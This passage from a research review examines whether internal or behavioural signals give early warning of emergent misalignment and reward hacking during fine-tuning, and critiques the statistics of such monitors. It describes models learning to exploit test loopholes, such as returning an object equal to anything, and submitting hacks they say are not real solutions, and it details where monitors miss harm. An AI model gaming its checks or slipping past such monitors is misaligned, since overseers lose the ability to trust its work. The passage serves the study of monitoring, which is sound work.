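Here *h*ₖ is the average activation at checkpoint *k*, *h*₀ is the average before fine-tuning, and *d* is the direction for one trait. Dividing by the length of *h*₀ makes drift comparable across models, since one model's activations can be about 80 times as large as another's. In the earlier example with two numbers, the activation (5, 5) has a length of 7.07 and its position fell from 7.0 to 5.4, so the drift is −1.6 / 7.07, or about −0.23.

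The seven drifts together form the drift vector. Most of the variation between runs (78.6% in the calibration runs) lay along a single line, along which models became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. But a model's position on that line isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous. Two Llama runs moved equally far along it, but the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the one trained on misinformation did so 29.2% of the time.

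Next, in the calibration step, the researchers learned how drift vectors relate to misaligned answers. They did 48 runs, using four datasets, four models and three random seeds. The datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths problems, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the model complies with a few harmful requests. For each model, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the rate of misaligned answers at a checkpoint from its drift vector.

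They then applied the forests unchanged to 36 new runs on three other datasets: number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtle misinformation about medicine, law and security. The error rates given earlier, 1.8% false negatives and 2.0% false positives, come from the 468 checkpoints in these runs.

The monitor did much worse at giving advance warning. In the 24 dangerous runs, four alarms were early, 16 were concurrent and four were late. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps, with a range from ten steps late to 20 steps early.

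The paper's error counts and lead times imply that all four early alarms came on risky financial advice, ten steps early in each of the three Llama runs and 20 steps early in one Qwen run. They also imply that three of the four late alarms came in the three Gemma runs on misinformation. This pattern is probably too regular to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Llama's activations changed before its behaviour. If the forest slightly overestimates Llama's misalignment rate on financial advice, its estimate will pass 6% too early every time, even when activations and behaviour change together.

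The monitor's design also favours detecting misalignment as it happens over predicting it. Nghiem and colleagues fitted each forest to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint as the recordings, so a perfect monitor would have had a lead time of zero in every run. They could test for advance warning by fitting the forests to the rate 20 steps later, using the recordings they already have.

It is also uncertain when the harmful behaviour began, because the researchers sampled only 72 answers from each checkpoint. Even if all 72 can be graded, a checkpoint with a true rate of 4% would count as dangerous about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 9% would count as safe about 21% of the time. A difference of one checkpoint in a single run is therefore weak evidence of which change came first.

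All five false positives came in runs that later passed 6%. The monitor raised no alarms in the 12 runs that stayed below 6%, so counted by run it had no false alarms. But those 12 runs were an easy test because they all used number sequences, which hardly moved the activations. Even if the runs had been independent and varied, the result would be compatible with false alarms in up to 22% of harmless runs.

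For this kind of harm, an alarm that comes when the harmful behaviour appears may be early enough. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to remove almost all of the misalignment that insecure code had caused in a GPT-4o model. A developer who learns of the problem at the checkpoint where it appears could therefore still repair the model. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to reverse, and for those an earlier alarm would be more useful.

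### Harmful training or any training

Fine-tuning on almost anything moves a model's activations, so Nghiem and colleagues checked how much their choice of directions mattered. When they replaced the seven trait directions with random ones, the monitor missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints instead of 1.8%. With seven meaningful but unrelated directions, such as formality, humour and warmth, it missed 36.9%.

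Even the random directions caught more than half of the dangerous checkpoints, probably because the dangerous runs in this study tended to move the activations further than the harmless ones. A monitor that used only the total size of the change, with no directions, missed 24.0% of dangerous checkpoints at the same false positive rate as the full monitor. So a large part of the full monitor's success comes from measuring how much a model has changed, and the trait directions add the rest.

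A matched benign control is a better test of whether the monitor responds to harm. The researchers took a dataset of answers that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They fine-tuned every model three times on each version, so the runs differed only in the content of the answers. Averaged over the three runs, the reckless answers led to misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, depending on the model, while the safe answers led to rates below 0.5%.

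The safe answers still moved Llama 72% as far as the reckless ones did, and Qwen 65% as far, so an alarm based on distance alone could easily have gone off. The trait monitor's final estimate stayed below 6% in all 12 safe runs. Across all checkpoints of both versions, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones.

These results depend on the model and on the statistical method. For Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints, the monitor missed four. When the researchers replaced the random forests with a linear method, the monitor raised an alarm at all 45 of Mistral's safe checkpoints.

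Persona vectors, a simpler alternative, are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits. Runjin Chen and others introduced them in 2025 and used them to monitor and predict how fine-tuning changes a model's personality. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the "evil" vector to compare it with their own monitor. They generated 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses from each model, discarded the unsuitable pairs, and subtracted the average helpful activation from the average evil one.

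This is the monitor mentioned earlier, which missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 25.5% of safe ones. Using a random forest instead of a linear method reduced false alarms to 8.4% of safe checkpoints but increased misses to 14.7% of dangerous ones. A single evil direction contains a lot of information about emergent misalignment, though less than the seven traits together. Nghiem and colleagues give lead times only for the seven-trait monitor, so their comparison doesn't show whether monitoring a persona vector would have given an earlier warning.

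### Changing the conditions

The seven-trait monitor worked well when the models, training method and kind of harm were similar to those in the calibration runs. When Nghiem and colleagues tested it under several other conditions, the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed varied widely.

| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Same four models, new datasets | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 rewords the prompts that define the traits | 8.8% |
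| Training changes all the weights, not just LoRA's additional ones | 21.7% |
| New model: Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0% |
| New model: Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 100% |
| The larger Qwen, after calibration on its own runs | 16.4% |
| Calibration data include no harmful advice | 7.6% |
| Calibration data include neither harmful advice nor extreme sports | 68.0% |
| The model is already misaligned when training starts | 100% |

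The monitor transferred to Phi-4 but failed completely on the larger Qwen, even though it already covered a smaller Qwen and the two new models are about the same size. Nobody could have predicted this from the error rates on the original four models.

The forests need examples of dangerous checkpoints in the calibration data to learn from. Without the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data, only Mistral had more than a handful left. The monitor still worked for Mistral, missing 1.9% of dangerous checkpoints, but it missed all of them in the other three models. This is a drawback for an early-warning system, because the developer has to produce the harm on purpose, several times, before the monitor can detect it.

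When training changes all the weights, the drift reaches its full size within ten steps, by the first checkpoint after the start. Checkpoints this far apart would leave almost no time for a warning, even with a perfect signal. The failure on models that were already misaligned probably has a different cause. Drift measures distance from the starting point, and a model that starts out misaligned may not have much further to move.

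Long training runs cause the opposite problem, false alarms, because harmless drift accumulates. In harmless runs of 626 steps, an alarm based only on distance along the main line went off at about 69% of checkpoints. The researchers largely solved this by adding the number of training steps and a long harmless run to the calibration. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice, and its false positive rate was zero for three models and 2.8% for Gemma.

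### Forecasting reward hacking

Everything so far concerns models that learn from example answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. Reward hacking suits a study of timing because the model usually starts out solving the tasks honestly and cheats more as training goes on.

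Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained seven open models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole lets a program return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. They used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether the programs worked. The share of programs that passed the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

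Beigi and colleagues propose that a model learns about the scoring before it starts to cheat regularly. They measured how well models could judge whether a program solves the task, predict whether the weak tests will accept it, and describe how to exploit those tests. These abilities appeared in that order, all before hacking became sustained. Models that scored highly on these abilities at a checkpoint with little visible hacking later hacked a lot.

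This is early in the sense that matters most to a developer, because the sign and the harm appear in the same run. Beigi and colleagues also report that the score predicts later hacking beyond what the current rate of hacking predicts. A complete claim needs this kind of comparison with outputs, which neither the toxic persona study nor the trait-space study makes.

However, Beigi and colleagues calculate the score from the model's outputs, not its activations, although they call their method a "direct probe". They show the model a program, ask it one question about each of the three abilities, and have two other language models grade its replies from 0 to 5. Anyone who can query each checkpoint could do the same.

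The researchers also studied activations. At one reference checkpoint, they found a direction for each ability by subtracting the average activation for low-graded replies from the average for high-graded ones. They then used these directions to follow the abilities through training. The activations contained information about all three abilities before the model began its reply. But the directions come from the grades, so the activations along them should rise and fall with the replies. Showing that activations give an earlier warning would require comparing when the activations and the replies cross their thresholds. If the reference checkpoint comes late in the run, a developer also wouldn't have the directions in time.

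The early sign precedes frequent hacking, which may be what a developer cares about, but it doesn't necessarily precede the first hack. In the paper's example of a single task, the model first uses the fake-equality trick at step 40, apparently treating it as a proper solution. By step 140 it writes that the trick doesn't solve the problem and submits it anyway. A developer who searched the programs for the trick would have found it 100 steps earlier.

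Even before a training run begins, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when hacking will take over. It uses records of how models behaved in other runs, and answers sampled from the new run's model before its training starts. For each coding task, the program stores the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it, or do something else. At each simulated training step, the program draws some answers at random from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for all the tasks using rules learned from real runs about how successful answers of each kind spread.

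Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used it to make predictions for eight training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model, which differed from the original runs in, for example, task order or learning rate. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers were hacks. The simulator's prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. An estimate from five real runs of the same set-up was off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much between runs.

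The simulator is a strong baseline for judging any internal signal of reward hacking, because it needs no access to activations and gives its forecast before the developer has paid for the run. However, it requires that somebody can already recognise the hacks and that the new run uses the same pool of tasks. A developer would also probably want to intervene long before half of the answers are hacks.

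The simulator also predicts only the range of dates when harmful behaviour might start in a given set-up, not the date in a particular run. Two runs with the same settings can turn harmful at quite different times. An internal signal could be useful if it distinguished between runs that look the same from outside. Researchers could test this by repeating one set-up many times and checking whether the signal rises earlier in the runs that turn harmful earlier.

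### Hallucination before malice

A simple behavioural sign may also come before malicious answers in fine-tuning. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on normal, mildly bad and strongly bad versions of medical and maths data. They tested all six runs every two steps. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination, meaning invented facts and unfounded claims, and for "evil", meaning an active wish to harm or manipulate.

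In the medical runs on bad data, hallucination rose sharply from step 2, while malicious answers began to appear at steps 14 to 16. Park and colleagues report a lead time of 18 to 22 checkpoints, which doesn't match those figures. With a checkpoint every two steps, the gap between the two onsets is 12 to 14 steps, or six to seven checkpoints. A lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints would be 36 to 44 steps, but by step 20 the evil scores had already reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one.

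Even the shorter gap is a clearer lead than most of those in the trait-space study, though the results can't be compared directly because the models, data and definitions of harm differ. But hallucination is an obvious baseline for an internal monitor, and a future study could measure both at the same checkpoints.

In the maths runs, hallucination also rose above 60, but the evil score never reached 1. Hallucination rose in all four runs on bad data and malice followed in two, so treating hallucination as a warning of malice would have given a false alarm half the time. With so few runs, the actual rate of false alarms could be very different, but these runs show that hallucination doesn't always lead to malice.

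Park and colleagues suggest that hallucination comes first because it is easier to learn. In their view, a model picks up false claims in its original training, and safety training only suppresses them, whereas malice requires a more thorough change. A simpler explanation is that training on wrong answers directly teaches a model to state falsehoods. Hallucination would then show only that the training was taking effect, and would not help predict which models go on to become malicious.

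### The timing evidence compared

The table brings together the signals discussed above. Persona vectors appear as Nghiem and colleagues tested them.

| Signal | Harm | Sense of "early" | Lead time | Control used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona latent, internal (Wang and colleagues) | Misaligned answers to 44 questions | Smaller share of bad data | None, since each dose is a separate finished model | Models fine-tuned on correct answers |
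| Drift along seven traits, internal (Nghiem and colleagues) | More than 6% misaligned answers | Earlier checkpoint of the same run | Median 0 steps, from 10 late to 20 early | Safe answers to the same prompts; random and unrelated directions |
| Persona vector for "evil", internal (Nghiem and colleagues) | More than 6% misaligned answers | Earlier checkpoint of the same run | Not given | Harmless number-sequence runs |
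| Replies to questions about the scoring, behavioural (Beigi and colleagues) | Sustained reward hacking | Earlier checkpoint of the same run | Positive, but only relative to sustained hacking | Runs with the loopholes closed; runs with random rewards |
| Simulation based on other runs and the starting model's answers, behavioural (Deng and colleagues) | Hacking in at least half of answers | Before training starts | The whole period up to onset, predicted to within 11.3% on average | Estimates from five real runs of each set-up |
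| Hallucination, behavioural (Park and colleagues) | Malicious answers | Earlier checkpoint of the same run | 12 to 14 steps in medical runs; no malice followed in maths runs | Runs on normal medical and maths data |

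## Would the same signal have appeared if no harm were coming?

Many internal changes would have appeared even if no harm were coming, because fine-tuning alters almost everything researchers can measure in a model. A change is a warning only if it separates harmful runs from harmless ones more clearly than would be expected by chance, given how many signals researchers searched. The same problem arises within a single answer, where some probes that seem to predict harmful behaviour may only be detecting a harmful request.

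### Unrelated things that drift together

Suppose a fine-tuning run makes a model's answers longer, so that they contain more commas, and also makes more of them harmful.

| Step | Commas per answer | Change | Harmful answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | 0% | |
| 10 | 12 | +2 | 2% | +2 |
| 20 | 13 | +1 | 4% | +2 |
| 30 | 15 | +2 | 5% | +1 |
| 40 | 16 | +1 | 6% | +1 |

The correlation between commas and harmful answers is 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It is high only because both went up. The correlation between their changes is 0, because harmful answers rose by 1.5 points on average whether commas rose by two or by one.

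The statistician Udny Yule described "nonsense correlations" between unrelated time series in 1926. In his best-known example, the death rate in England and Wales fell between 1866 and 1911 along with the share of marriages held in the Church of England, and the two had a correlation of 0.95. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that the problem also arises without a steady trend. They simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. A standard test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time found a significant relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs.

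Each training checkpoint is the previous checkpoint's weights plus an update, so most internal measurements drift during a run. Many will therefore correlate strongly with any harm that grows during the same run.

One remedy is differencing, which means comparing changes instead of levels, as in the table. For an early-warning claim, researchers should compare the change in the signal over one interval with the change in harm over the next. But differencing magnifies sampling error. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful and researchers sample 100 at each checkpoint, the measured rate is typically off by about 2.2 percentage points, and the change between two checkpoints by about 3.1. Errors that large would hide real changes of one or two points, so a weak correlation after differencing doesn't prove that a signal is useless.

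Researchers can also use the training step number and the harm measured so far to forecast later harm, then check whether adding the signal improves the forecast. A signal that only tracks training progress will not improve it.

The most convincing remedy is to compare whole runs. If commas increase just as fast in runs that stay harmless, the increase is not a warning sign, even if it closely tracks the harm in other runs.

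### Counting runs instead of checkpoints

Checkpoints of the same run are too alike to count as separate cases. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent cases they are worth:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of checkpoints, *m* is the number per run, and *ρ* is the correlation between checkpoints of the same run. The trait-space monitor's 468 test checkpoints came from 36 runs, or 13 per run. If *ρ* was 0.8, which is only a guess, those checkpoints carry about as much information as 44 independent cases. If *ρ* was 1, they carry as much as 36, one for each run.

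With few runs, a signal unrelated to harm can perfectly separate harmful runs from harmless ones by chance. Suppose three runs turn harmful and three do not. There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six, so an unrelated signal would be highest in the three harmful runs 5% of the time. With one run of each kind, it would be higher in the harmful run half the time, no matter how many checkpoints or prompts the researchers measured.

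*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compares three versions of the model Qwen3-235B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. Costa and Vicente asked each version to play 1,000 personas and recorded its activations at 94 layers. In the insecure version the activations varied along fewer directions, most clearly in the final layers. But each fine-tuned version came from a single training run, and Costa and Vicente state that their error ranges cover variation between personas, with the three models held fixed. The result is therefore precise for these three models but weak evidence of what a second run on insecure code would do.

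Checkpoints from the same run are similar, which can also inflate a probe's accuracy. If researchers divide checkpoints at random between a training set and a test set, almost every test checkpoint has a close neighbour in the training set. A flexible probe can then predict the outcome by matching the test checkpoint to its run. To prevent this, researchers should put all checkpoints from a run in the same set.

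### Which comparisons to demand

Even with enough runs, a signal needs a comparison case. The table lists five, each with the conclusion to draw if the signal is just as strong there.

| Comparison | What the researchers do | If the signal is just as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Matched benign control | Repeat the training with harmless data | Any training of this kind produces it |
| Random directions | Measure movement along arbitrary directions | The activations moved, but not towards anything in particular |
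| Untrained network | Analyse a network with random weights | The method is picking up the input text, or noise |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign "harmful" and "harmless" at random | The analysis finds patterns where none exist |
| Control task | Give each word, or other group of examples, a random label | The probe can succeed by memorising |

The matched benign control is the most important one for early warnings because it answers this question most directly. In Costa and Vicente's behavioural experiments, four models each played 100 personas and answered every question on a moral questionnaire ten times. The models' consistency, measured by how little their repeated answers varied, fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Most of the drop therefore came from fine-tuning on code, whether or not it was insecure, and without the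 control all of it could have been mistaken for a sign of misalignment.

The control also helped identify a more specific sign: large differences between repeated answers. When answers varied after secure-code training, they differed by only one point on the six-point scale about 70% of the time. After insecure-code training, they differed by two or more points in 49% to 74% of such cases, depending on the model. In GPT-4o, the highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and question after insecure-code training, compared with two after secure-code training and none before fine-tuning.

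Researchers also need to check that the control is harmless. Fine-tuning on secure code, for example, lowered Qwen3's alignment score from 93.1 to 82.1 out of 100. If a control run also becomes somewhat misaligned, a signal that responds to harm should appear there too, and researchers who count it as a false alarm will underrate the signal.

Comparing the chosen direction with random ones tests whether the choice of direction matters. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically captures 1/√4096, or about 1.6%, of the length of any movement. A shift along the harmlessness direction equal to 10% of the total movement would therefore be about six times what a random direction captures. This test is fairly easy to pass because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and any direction derived from real text is likely to capture more movement than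 a random one. Comparing it with meaningful but unrelated directions, such as formality, is a harder test. The trait-space study used both kinds of comparison.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. Brain scans divide the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests, so some voxels passed by chance.

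In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues repeated the dead salmon experiment on BERT, the language model from the grammar study. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of its activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A simple probe trained on its activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

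Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations in this example. Méloux and colleagues are more worried about results that are well above chance but no better than the same method achieves on a network with random weights. Such a network still preserves information about the words in a review, so its activations for "terrible" differ from those for "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. The probe's success would then be evidence about the reviews and the probe rather than about anything the network had learned.

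Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues found latents that seemed interpretable even in networks with random weights. An easily labeled latent, such as one for sarcasm, may therefore reflect the text the network was reading rather than anything the network learned.

Méloux and colleagues propose running the whole analysis on several randomised versions of the network and comparing the results with those from the real one. With *B* randomised versions, the lowest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the randomised networks are a fair comparison) is 1/(*B* + 1), so the test needs at least 20 versions to get below 5%. It can take little compute because researchers only have to train the probe.

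Claims about emergent misalignment are claims that fine-tuning on bad data changed the model. A good comparison is therefore the same model before fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning on harmless data. An untrained network is usually too easy a comparison. If a probe works as well on the original model and the harmlessly fine-tuned one as on the model trained on bad data, it isn't detecting what the bad data did.

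### Searching two million latents

Researchers had thousands of chances to find a signal in the dead salmon's brain, and they have far more with a sparse autoencoder. OpenAI's had 2.1 million latents. If none were related to harm, and researchers tested each one at a threshold that an irrelevant latent passes 0.1% of the time, about 2,100 would pass on average. If many latents rise and fall together, the number in a particular study could be much higher or lower, but the average would be the same.

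A latent can separate harmful runs from harmless ones perfectly by luck. Suppose researchers have ten of each. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten runs out of 20, so an irrelevant latent has a 1 in 184,756 chance of being higher in every harmful run than in any harmless one. Among 2.1 million latents, about 11 would do this by chance.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 2.1 million latents, the threshold becomes about 0.000002%. In the example with 20 runs, if the test used only the ranking of the readings, even a latent that separated the runs perfectly would miss that threshold by a factor of more than 200. A more lenient approach accepts some false discoveries and estimates how many there are. If 3,000 latents passed the 0.1% threshold and chance alone would produce 2,100, about 70% of the discoveries would be false.

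Held-out confirmation is often more practical. Researchers use one set of runs to choose a few candidates and fix the layer, method and threshold, then test those candidates once on new runs. With five harmful and five harmless new runs, an irrelevant latent has a 1 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly. The chance that any of the 11 lucky latents would pass is only about 4%, while a real signal should pass most of the time.

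Researchers must not use the new runs in the search. If a latent fails on those runs and the researchers then try another layer on them, the runs have become part of the search. Researchers should also use the new runs to estimate the signal's strength, because the highest score in a large search is usually partly due to luck. Méloux and colleagues point out that neuroscience had the same problem when non-independent analyses produced implausibly strong correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

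The toxic persona latent came from a search of this kind, but it then had to pass a steering test.

Counting latents may understate the size of a search. If researchers try one direction at 30 layers, with four ways of averaging and five thresholds, they have tested 600 versions of the same signal. A reader can't correct for this unless the paper reports every version, including those that failed.

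### Probes that memorise

A probe can also succeed by memorising which label goes with which word. In 2019 most researchers judged probes by their accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggested also measuring how well the same probe learns a meaningless task.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word one of 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

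| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the small neural network was much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

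Ordinary label shuffling wouldn't have revealed this. If each occurrence of "cat" gets a new random label, the word has no fixed label to memorise, and both probes should do no better than chance on new sentences.

Researchers can adapt control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning help it solve a task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on outcomes shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

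This control would also suit studies of training runs. Researchers could shuffle the outcomes among different runs at the same training step, which keeps the share of harmful cases at each step unchanged. A probe that detects only how far training has progressed would perform just as well on the shuffled outcomes.

Low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control task relies on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, but network activations that clearly identify each word make any word-by-word task easier.

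### Predicting the rest of an answer

Claims about single answers are a good test of these controls because researchers can easily collect thousands of answers, and because there is an obvious rival explanation, which is that the probe may be responding to the prompt.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers nine times out of ten to prompt A and once out of ten to prompt B. A probe that detects only which prompt was used gives every answer to A a high score and every answer to B a low one. The probe's AUROC is 0.90 if we pool ten answers to each prompt, but only 0.5 within either prompt, because its scores there don't distinguish unsafe answers from safe ones. The deciding control is therefore to sample many answers to the same prompt and check whether the probe separates the answers that turn out unsafe from the rest.

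#### Before the first word

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained probes on harmful and benign examples, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 before the model had written anything. They describe the probes' output as the probability that a prompt will lead to a harmful response, but a probe could reach that score by recognising harmful requests, whether or not the model then complies.

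The probe that Goel and colleagues use reads the activations of a fixed reference model, so its score for a given request doesn't change when the model in training becomes dangerous. In one test, harmful fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully from 0.33% to 96.92%, and the probe can't warn of that change. This doesn't matter for their purpose, which is to choose which training examples call for tighter limits on how far the model may move. Their method kept the rate of harmful answers at 3.67%.

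Other evidence suggests that recognising a harmful request has little to do with how a model will respond. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares Llama 3 8B with two variants that differ in how safely they answer. In all three, probes easily distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. The paper notes that the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so the probes may have detected differences in topic or phrasing.

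A probe that responds to a prompt's wording could give the same signal when no harm is coming. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts relied largely on the form of the instruction and on trigger words. In one set of tests, they were 99% to 100% accurate on the original prompts but only 18% to 37% accurate on versions designed to remove those cues. Another useful check is to leave an entire dataset out of training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that Fomin (2026) found this lowered the AUROC of malicious-prompt classifiers by 8 to 16 percentage points.

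#### During the reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, set a harder task. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The probe had to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. Every prompt was a harmful request, so recognising harmful requests would not help the probe predict which.

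Researchers cut each chain of thought short after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and recorded whether the answer was safe. Their probe read the activations at the end of each sentence. They measured its success with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals found. On one benchmark, random guessing that predicted refusals as often as they occurred scored 27. The probe scored about 50 before the model had done any reasoning and 75 to 80 once the reasoning was complete.

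Nearly half of the improvement over guessing was therefore available from the start. Some harmful requests are more likely to be refused than others, and a probe can learn this from the prompt. Chan and colleagues also found that probes trained on complete reasoning worked well on early parts of it, and they suggest that the model may largely determine its response early. But the probes would also work well on early reasoning if the prompt determined the response.

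The rise from 50 to 75 or more is better evidence that the probe tracks something that develops during the reasoning. Chan and colleagues also report that the probe beat the best text-based monitor by 13 points on average, mostly on cases where the written reasoning contradicted the final answer. The text-based monitors also had the prompt, so access to it can't alone explain that advantage. Researchers would still need to test the probe on repeated answers to the same prompt to determine whether it tracks the prompt or something that develops during the reasoning.

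*REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt-only comparison. The AUROC of its risk probes rose from the prompt to the fifth token of the reasoning, so the early reasoning added information that the probes couldn't read from the prompt alone. Zhang and colleagues looked for a safety direction using 170 pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, so that differences in topic couldn't produce it.

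Holding the prompt constant can make an apparent signal vanish. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) tests a method that scores each answer by how closely its embedding, a list of numbers summarising the text, matches that of an average safe answer. On prompts that had received both safe and unsafe answers, the method's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. On pairs of answers to the same prompt, it was between 0.46 and 0.50, while answer length alone gave 0.60.

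Another test is to stop an answer while it is still safe, have the model continue it many times, and count the unsafe continuations. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, reports that the developers of another monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, used this method to label their training data. If several partial answers to the same prompt are all still safe, and those with higher monitor scores lead to more unsafe continuations, the monitor is predicting harm that isn't yet in the text. Ant Group's own benchmark tests whether a monitor stays silent while an answer is harmless and reacts promptly once it becomes unsafe. It therefore rewards detecting harm as it appears and could penalize a monitor that gives advance warning.

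#### Which model is running?

Monitors for reward hacking can rely on a different shortcut. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They gave both copies the same prompts, split their activations into latents, and trained a classifier to tell which copy each activation came from. They then used the classifier to estimate the probability of hacking at every token.

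Using identical prompts ensures that the classifier can't rely on the prompt alone. But its training labels record which copy was running, not whether a particular answer was a hack. Any lasting difference between the copies, such as a tendency to write longer sentences, could be enough to tell them apart. Wilhelm and colleagues also tested models trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples, and the monitor's average estimate generally rose with the share of hacking examples. A classifier that only measured how much a model resembled the hack-trained copy would give the same result.

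They also compared the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. For the fully hack-trained models, F1 was between 0.78 and 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. High F1 scores can be misleading when hacks are common. If 90% of a model's answers are hacks, a monitor that labels every answer a hack gets an F1 of 0.95.

Researchers could settle this by taking one model that hacks only some of the time and checking whether the monitor separates its hacks from its honest answers to the same prompt. They should also replace the ordinary instructions with honest solutions to the tasks in the hacking dataset, which would serve as a matched benign control.

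The timing results don't answer this question either. In Llama, the estimated probability of hacking was high early in the reasoning and then fell, which could be an early sign of a hack or just a sign that the hack-trained copy was running. In Qwen, it rose towards the end, when there was less time left to intervene. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that signals of hacking often appear earlier in the activations than in the final output, but GPT-4o judged only complete answers. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4o the same partial answers as the monitor.

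## What has the study of tipping points learned about its own warning signals?

Ecologists and climate scientists have found that their best-known warning signals appear before some abrupt changes, but also in systems that stay stable, and that many collapses happen without them. Most of these signals are based on critical slowing down, the tendency of some systems to recover more and more slowly from small disturbances before they change abruptly. Training a model, or talking to one, probably does not meet the conditions for this effect, but AI researchers could easily repeat the mistakes that earlier researchers made in testing it.

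### Slower recovery and larger swings

Suppose fertiliser is slowly washing into a clear lake. At first, the water clears within days after a storm stirs up the mud. As the nutrients build up, it takes longer to clear after each storm. Past a certain nutrient level, called the tipping point, the clear state is no longer stable and the water stays murky.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, use a standard equation for this kind of collapse:

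d*x*/d*t* = *r* − *x*²

Here *x* is the state of the system and *r* stands for outside conditions, which get worse as *r* falls. While *r* is positive, the system has a stable state at *x* = √*r*. After a small push, the system returns to that state at a rate of 2√*r*, so recovery slows as *r* falls. When *r* reaches zero, the stable state disappears.

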